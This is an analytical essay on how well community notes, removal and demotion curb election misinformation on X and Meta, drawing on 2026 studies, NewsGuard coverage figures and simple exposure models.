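In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) looked directly at what users posted after a note corrected them. Their data, first published in August 2026, cover 19,854 accounts and 11.9 million original posts, spanning the four weeks before and after each note. The comparison group was users whose similar posts had received proposed notes that X never displayed.

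After a first note, the number of original posts barely changed (−0.1%, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of misleading posts, as classified by a GPT language model, rose by an estimated 3.8%, but the interval runs from a 0.7% fall to an 8.4% rise, so the increase could be chance. If the method is sound, this result rules out all but a tiny improvement. However, it covers only four days on either side of the note, and authors might take longer to change.

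Some accounts may post more misleading content afterwards. Among the quarter of accounts with the most misleading content beforehand, original posts rose by 10.2% and misleading posts by 8.3%. The rise in misleading posts is only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. The clearest increase was in misleading posts that were neither political nor highly toxic. For misleading posts that were political or highly toxic, which would include most election falsehoods, the estimated rise of 4.3% could easily be due to chance.

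The study couldn't include accounts that had closed or been suspended before the researchers collected the data. It is still good evidence against assuming that authors who delete a noted post have learned from it. Unlike Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders, a note doesn't reduce an account's reach, so an author who keeps the same followers has little practical reason to change.

### How many false posts got a note in 2026

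All of these effects depend on a note appearing. In October 2026, NewsGuard checked posts on X that made false claims about the midterms. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% had no note and only 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts carried a note.

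The 93.1% is a share of posts, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear, although NewsGuard described it as a share of false claims. The two shares can differ because one claim can appear in dozens of posts. NewsGuard also chose the posts itself, so the figure describes only its sample, not all false posts about the midterms.

Other checks of coverage give quite different numbers:

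| Posts checked | Platform | Share with a visible note |
|---|---|---|
| About 188 posts with false midterm claims, 2026 | X | 6.9% |
| 283 misleading posts about US elections, 2024 | X | 26% |
| Posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 | X | 20.5% |
| Posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 | Instagram | 3.0% |

The 2024 figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as reported by Fortune (2024). The drop from 26% to 6.9% in the first two rows is not evidence that coverage collapsed, because the samples appear to differ. Stewart and colleagues describe the 2024 result as the share of accurate notes that failed to win enough agreement, which suggests that the sample included only posts for which someone had already proposed an accurate note. NewsGuard's sample had no such requirement.

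Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* reached a similar conclusion about X around the 2024 European elections, using claims that more than 40 fact-checking organisations had reviewed.

Low coverage shrinks the overall effect drastically. If notes reach 6.9% of false posts and cut each one's reposts by 11.6%, they reduce reposts of false posts as a whole by only 0.8%. The true figure could be higher because notes tend to go to popular posts. If noted posts would have had 3.2 times as many reposts as the others, as in the pilot, the reduction would be about 2%. (This combines coverage in 2026 with an effect measured in 2023, so it is only a rough guide.)

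### Meta's notes

When Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, it cited three figures as signs of success in the United States: more than 1.4 million contributors, over 50,000 notes written, and more than 200 million people who saw a note in July. Mündges objects that none of these figures shows whether notes work. The last would rise if notes appeared on a larger share of misleading posts, but also if Americans saw more misleading posts.

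Meta also said that it was publishing twice as many notes a day as its American fact-checkers had published fact-checks. That comparison makes sense only if it leaves out copies of posts. Meta's software also applied each fact-check to copies, and Mündges notes that the company put fact-checking labels on 49.3 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025 alone. A community note covers one post, so each copy has to go through the whole process again. Millions of the fact-checking labels could be on copies that nobody saw, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap between labels and notes.

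The table's 3.0% figure for Instagram comes from *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The posts without notes included a false claim of voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. The figure is also low partly because the two groups choose different things to check, so it doesn't mean that notes missed 97% of all falsehoods.

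For the midterms, the notes that Mantzarlis collected had one advantage over the old programme, which was that some of them corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. An auditor who counted every political note as a correction would overstate how much the notes programme did.

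In September, the Oversight Board told Meta that notes are not a sufficient replacement for fact-checking and urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta has not said what result from its test in Latin America would persuade it to keep both. Nobody outside the programme can see the notes during the test, so it can't measure their effect on readers.

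### How much notes depend on fact-checkers

If the volunteers who write community notes rely on professional fact-checks, cutting fact-checkers' funding could make the notes worse. Borenstein and colleagues examined 664,000 English notes on X from 2021 to January 2025. At least 5% linked to a fact-checking source. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Many claims of election fraud are connected to a broader narrative or conspiracy theory, and notes on posts of this kind were about twice as likely to cite a fact-checking source.

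The researchers conclude that successful notes rely heavily on professional fact-checking. Stewart and colleagues looked at notes in many languages and called the reliance minimal, though they also found that contributors rate notes citing fact-checkers as more helpful. "Minimal" fits the numbers better, since 93% of helpful notes cite no fact-checker. But counting links misses some of the reliance, because a volunteer may cite a newspaper article that drew on a fact-check, or read a fact-check and then link to the original document.

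Stewart and colleagues also cite a Spanish report which found that 12% of notes citing a fact-check were published, compared with 8.3% of all notes. Citing a fact-check may have helped, but selection bias is again a problem, because fact-checkers tend to choose claims that they can clearly disprove, and contributors would find those easier to agree on anyway.

### The posts without labels

A label on one false post may make other false posts look more credible, because readers assume that posts without labels have been checked and found accurate. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) summarises their experiment, in which "disputed" or "false" labels made people less likely to believe and share the labelled falsehoods but more likely to believe and share unlabelled ones. The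 effect is not entirely harmful, since accurate news without a label also benefited, according to *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (2023).

Related experiments have had mixed results. Yaqub and colleagues found that credibility warnings didn't significantly affect how much people shared true news. Clayton and colleagues found that general warnings about misinformation made people believe true news less, the opposite of implied truth. Neither result directly contradicts Pennycook and colleagues, because the first concerns true news and the second concerns warnings that aren't attached to a particular post. But they show that the wording and placement of a warning can change the direction of its side effect.

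When coverage is low, even a tiny implied truth effect matters. If notes reach a share *c* of false posts and reduce sharing of those posts by *a*, the benefit disappears once sharing of the other false posts rises by

*a* × *c* / (1 − *c*)

assuming that all the posts are equally popular. With a reduction of 11.6% and coverage of 6.9%, a rise of just 0.9% would be enough. At 50% coverage, it would take a rise of 11.6%. Then again, people who rarely see a note may not infer anything from its absence.

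Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether notes on some posts make posts without notes spread further. This effect could bias studies like theirs, which use posts without notes as the comparison. If those posts spread further because of notes elsewhere on the platform, the studies will overestimate how much a note reduces a post's spread. X could measure the effect by hiding all notes from a random group of users and checking whether they share fewer of the false posts that have no note than other users do.

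In Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, labelling some accurate headlines as true reduced the problem. Community Notes had no equivalent when Chuai, Tian and colleagues studied it. Contributors could mark a post as "not misleading", but X did not show those notes to the public.

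## Comparing removal, demotion and labels on one scale

Published estimates for removal, demotion and labels are hard to rank because they rarely measure the same outcome. Slaughter and colleagues found that a community note cut a post's later reposts by 46.1% but its later views by only 13.5%, so the effect differs more than threefold within one study depending on the outcome chosen. Other studies also differ in platform, subject and period. McCabe and colleagues counted links to unreliable websites on Twitter around the time of a riot, while Broniatowski and colleagues counted engagement with Facebook vaccine groups over 15 months.

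Experiments on labels also differ in what they record. Survey experiments record what people say they would share, whereas mock platforms record what people do, but in a setting they know is artificial (*Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026). In *How can we combat online misinformation?*, Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022) also blame the difficulty of comparing measures on the lack of an integrated approach to research.

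Counting statistically significant results doesn't help much in comparing removal, demotion and labels. Karami and colleagues list 35 earlier results and mark 6 of 9 as significant for removal, 5 of 7 for reduced visibility, and 11 of 19 for labels and other information. But whether a result is significant doesn't show how large the effect is. They also mark Slaughter and colleagues' result as not significant, although the intervals in that study exclude zero for reposts, likes, replies and views.

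### Views prevented

A fairer comparison asks what share of misinformation views each measure prevents:

cut in exposure = *c* × *s* × *r*

Coverage, *c*, is the share of all misinformation views that would have gone to the posts the measure reaches. The share of those views still to come when the platform acts is *s*, and the share of these later views that the measure prevents is *r*. A deleted post gets no more views, so *r* is 1 for removal.

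| Illustrative case | *c* | *s* | *r* | Cut in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 35% |
| Demotion | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
| Community notes | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real platform. Only the coverage of notes is based on data, from NewsGuard's 2026 sample of false midterm claims on X. The demotion row assumes that a platform will demote some posts it isn't sure enough to delete, and that it will demote posts sooner than it would delete them.

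Measured values for the other inputs mostly make the results smaller. For notes, an *r* of 0.4 is about right for reposts but much too high for views. The posts that Slaughter and colleagues studied would have averaged 2.89 million views without a note. About 41% of those views were still to come when the note appeared, and the note prevented 13.5% of these remaining views. With 7% coverage, notes would therefore cut views by 0.4%, or by about 1% if posts with notes lead in popularity by as much as they did in the pilot.

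Counting the posts that people delete after a note appears adds little to *r*. Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, found about seven more deletions per 100 tweets when a note scored just high enough to appear. Even if all the extra deletions happened the moment the note appeared, *r* would rise only from 0.135 to about 0.2.

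For removal, *s* is the uncertain number. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that the median tweet gets half its views within about 80 minutes. At that rate, Twitter would have to delete a tweet within 41 minutes to prevent 70% of its views. YouTube, where a video's half-life was 8.8 days, would have four and a half days. But the tweets that matter most may keep drawing views for longer than the median tweet. In Renault and colleagues' data, tweets whose proposed notes never appeared took about five hours to get half their retweets.

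Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimated *s* for actual removals on Facebook, using engagement instead of views. They followed 2,551 American news pages around the attack on the US Capitol. From 14 December 2020 to 3 January 2021, 3,843 posts disappeared after a median of 21 hours online. Using other posts on the same pages for comparison, they estimated that these deletions prevented 21.2% of the engagement the posts would have had. On 12 January, Facebook also began deleting older posts. Deletions more than 30 hours after publication prevented only 0.6%.

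The 21.2% may be too low for Facebook's removals as a whole, because the data came from daily checks that could miss posts deleted within hours. It could also be too high for the posts the researchers saw, since some stayed up for as long as a day after the last check.

### When the order changes

The table changes one or more inputs at a time. For comparison, the illustrative demotion case gives a cut of 24%.

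| Scenario | Calculation | Cut in exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at the speed measured on Facebook | 0.5 × 0.21 × 1.0 | 11% |
| Removal as late as Facebook's slowest deletions | 0.5 × 0.006 × 1.0 | 0.3% |
| Quick removal, but only of the clearest cases | 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 21% |
| Demotion as late as the 11% removal case | 0.6 × 0.21 × 0.5 | 6% |
| Immediate notes on every false post | 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.135 | 13.5% |

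With 50% coverage, removal prevents fewer views than the illustrative demotion case if less than 48% of the views are still to come when the posts are removed. But removing a given set of posts would always prevent more views than demoting them at the same moment. Demotion prevents more views only when the platform uses it sooner or on more posts. That is plausible, since Meta used to demote suspected falsehoods while fact-checkers were still reviewing them.

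Notes do better than removal only if removal is very slow or notes become far quicker and more common. The 13.5% estimate for immediate notes on every post is probably too low, because it is based on the measured effect of mostly late notes, and early notes reduced subsequent reposts more.

The formula takes the number of false posts as given, so it leaves out any effect of deterring people from posting them. It also counts a view as prevented even if the person watches the same video on another platform. And it treats every remaining view as equally harmful, which undervalues labels, since their main purpose is to change what the viewer believes.

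To adjust roughly for belief, suppose a note also makes people who still see the post 25% less likely to believe it. Views that end in belief would fall by 1 − (0.865 × 0.75), or 35%, after the note appears. If 7% of false posts get notes, and 41% of those posts' views come after the note appears, the overall reduction would be only 1%. Improving the wording of notes can't achieve much while so few false posts have one.

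### A simulation of the 2020 election

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* compares several measures on the same data. The researchers began with 1.04 billion tweets about the 2020 US election and identified 430 false or misleading stories. They then modelled 454 bursts of rapid sharing, which included about 10.5 million posts. For each five-minute step, the model predicts

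expected posts = exp(*α* + *βv*)

where *α* sets the baseline rate of posting, *v* is the attention the story is getting and *β* is how strongly attention drives new posts. Attention rises with the number of followers of the people who have just posted, on a logarithmic scale, and fades over time. The researchers fitted the model to each burst and reran them all 500 times under each measure.

| Measure | What changes in the model | Median fall in posts |
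|---|---|---|
| Removal after 30 minutes | Posting on the story stops | 93.8% |
| Removal after 4 hours | Posting on the story stops | 55.6% |
| Slowed sharing after 4 hours | *v* falls by 10% | 45.3% |
| Nudges to share more carefully | Each post reaches 10% fewer followers | 26.4% |
| Bans that Twitter had made by early 2021 | 1,504 accounts disappear | 30% |
| Ban after three false stories, verified accounts only | Accounts disappear after a third story | 12.7% |
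| Modest combination | See below | 53.3% |
| Stronger combination | See below | 63.0% |

The 30% for Twitter's bans is suspect, because the published interval runs from 10.2% to 22.7% and doesn't contain it.

In the modest combination, Twitter slows 5% of stories after two hours and removes a fifth of those stories after four hours. It also nudges all users, keeps the existing bans and applies the three-strikes rule to verified accounts and those with over 100,000 followers. The stronger combination doubles the nudge and the share of stories slowed, halves the response times and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000.

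Removal contributes almost nothing to the modest combination, because it affects only 1% of stories. There is also little sign that the measures strengthen each other. If the nudge, the existing bans and the rule for verified accounts worked independently, they would together cut posts by 46% to 55%, depending on which figure for the bans is right, and the combination's 53.3% falls within that range.

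The model also makes slowed sharing look surprisingly effective. Expected posts depend exponentially on *v*, so a 10% fall in *v* reduces them by much more than 10%. If *βv* is 5, for example, expected posts drop by 39%. The 45.3% figure therefore doesn't mean that showing posts to 10% fewer people would nearly halve misinformation.

The rows also differ greatly in coverage. The removal figures assume that Twitter acts on every story and deletes everything matching the search terms, which would include news reports and corrections. If it acted on a random 20% of stories after four hours, the cut would be about 11%. The nudge reaches everyone from the start, so its 26.4% can't be used as an estimate for community notes, which appear late and on few posts.

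The model excludes stories about Dominion voting machines because these produced long periods of heavy discussion that didn't suit it. That is a serious gap for studying claims of a stolen election. The model also counts posts rather than views, and it covers only Twitter, which was already moderating during the election, so the baseline isn't an unmoderated network. The simulated total of 10.8 million posts was close to the 10.4 million observed, but that comparison only tests whether the model can reproduce 2020 as it happened. Nobody has tested its predictions about the measures in an experiment.

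### Other direct comparisons

In a simulation of how a different conspiracy theory spread, fact-checking worked much better than deletion. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021), in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*, modelled the claim that 5G phone masts caused or worsened COVID-19 as an epidemic. They fitted the model to 5,611 uses of ten hashtags on Twitter. The table shows the share of susceptible users who end up posting the claim when Twitter applies each measure at its strongest setting. Without any measure, the share is 77%.

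| Measure | Starting after 2 weeks | Starting after 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 16% | 43% |
| Deletion | 54% | 55% |
| Both | 3% | 22% |

The result depends on the model's version of "fact-checking", which resembles a public information campaign that persuades up to about 5% of susceptible users each week before they post anything. A community note, by contrast, reaches people already looking at a false post. The researchers also had no data to estimate the strength of each measure, so they chose the values themselves.

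Fact-checking also works better when it starts early. The 5G claim took about ten weeks to peak, so a campaign that began after two weeks had plenty of time to work, but one that began only two weeks before the peak was nearly useless. Many election rumours grow and fade within hours or days, which leaves no time for such a campaign unless officials can predict the rumour. Officials can sometimes do this, because false claims about late-counted votes and broken machines return at every election.

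Karami and colleagues compared the measures using tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported false claims about cancer. They looked for lasting changes after Twitter introduced removal in February 2017, reduced visibility in June 2018, and labels and other information in September 2020. The number of bots posting the claims fell by 84%, 87% and 72% after the three dates, in that order. The number of humans posting them didn't change significantly after any of the dates.

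These percentages can't be used to rank the measures, because Twitter kept earlier measures in place when it added new ones, and the study had no comparison group that was exempt from them. A third of the accounts also had no bot score, often because they no longer existed. The results for humans are very imprecise. Given the published standard errors, the number of people posting false claims after Twitter introduced labels could have fallen by 85% or risen by 86%.

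The effect of a label may also vary with the audience. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used language models to imitate users and added warnings to hateful posts in 15 ways. The warnings made one chain of reposts grow by an average of 45% but barely changed two others. This simulation is weak evidence about people, let alone election falsehoods, but it shows why a single value of *r* for all labels could be misleading. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) concludes from studies of real users that no action works equally well across users, outcomes and contexts.

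### What each measure costs

The same formula can estimate how many views legitimate posts lose by mistake. Suppose election posts get a million views in a week, 10,000 of them on false posts. In the illustrative cases, removal prevents 3,500 of the false views and demotion prevents 2,400. Now suppose the platform wrongly removes posts that would have had 0.5% of the legitimate views and, because it demotes on weaker evidence, wrongly demotes posts that would have had 1%. With the same values of *s* and *r* as before, legitimate posts lose about 3,500 views to removal and about 4,000 to demotion. Demotion total is higher because the platform makes more mistaken demotions, although each one loses a smaller share of a post's views.

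A company that raises *s* by cutting its response time from 21 hours to one should report its error rate before and after the change, because Truong and colleagues warn that working faster can make decisions less accurate.

Besides how many views a post loses, it matters whether its author knows what happened to it and can challenge the decision, and whether anyone outside the company can check what was done.

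| | Removal | Demotion | Community notes on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a mistake | Nobody can see a legitimate post | Fewer people see it | People see it with a misleading note |
| Visible to the author? | Usually | Often not | Yes, and to readers |
| Room for appeal | The platform can restore the post, perhaps after the vote | Authors can't challenge a demotion they don't know about | Authors can reply publicly, and raters can change a note's status |
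| Outside checking | Difficult unless someone saved the post | Very difficult without internal data | Notes and ratings are public |

Platforms also benefit when their enforcement is visible. *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation* (2025) describes removal as the most restrictive measure and one that clearly shows users what the platform prohibits. Secret demotion can't deter an author who never notices it, though that author also has less to protest about.

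Researchers can measure the small effect of notes fairly precisely, but the larger effects that platforms attribute to removal and demotion are much harder to verify, because outsiders can check less of the evidence. X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring software, which let Slaughter and colleagues audit the system independently. Even so, Renault and colleagues paid $5,000 a month for data on how tweets spread, and Slaughter and colleagues couldn't estimate what share of misleading posts got a note. Goldstein and colleagues could study removals only because another team happened to be saving Facebook posts every day, and Goldstein's team still had to infer which posts the company had deleted.

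### Free expression and the case for labels

A label leaves the post up, so voters can see both what a candidate claimed and why others dispute it. If the label is wrong, the platform can take it off, and no one will have lost the chance to read the post. Removal gives a private company more power over political speech than labeling does, and *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* warns that using it heavily would make companies "arbiters of truth".

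This view has some public support. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, asked American raters what platforms should do about 368 news articles, many of them from unreliable sites. Each article had 54 raters, split equally among liberals, conservatives and others, who had to look for evidence before answering. Labels had majority support for the most articles, and removal for the fewest.

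But labels were contentious too. For 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a label, so either decision would have gone against at least 30% of them. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on about the same number of articles, but each group was somewhat more likely to want action against the other side's sources.

The main objection to labels is that most false posts never get one. A platform that replaces removal and demotion with notes, but adds them to only 7% of false posts, has chosen to leave most false posts alone. Readers can also ignore a label. Slaughter and colleagues caution that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first.

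Some falsehoods also interfere with other people's political rights. Someone who believes a post giving the wrong polling date may lose their vote, and a correction after the polls close can't restore it. Supporters of labels can accept removing such a post, because the correct date is easy to check and deleting the post suppresses hardly any opinion. It is harder to justify removing claims that fraud decided an election, because they mix facts with opinions about whether to trust officials. Investigators may also need weeks to check them, so early removal would sometimes delete a claim before anyone knew whether it was true.

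For such claims, platforms can at least use a label to state what is known so far and update it as investigators learn more. This argument is strongest when labels appear quickly on most of the posts that need them. Neither X nor Meta has published figures showing that its notes do this.
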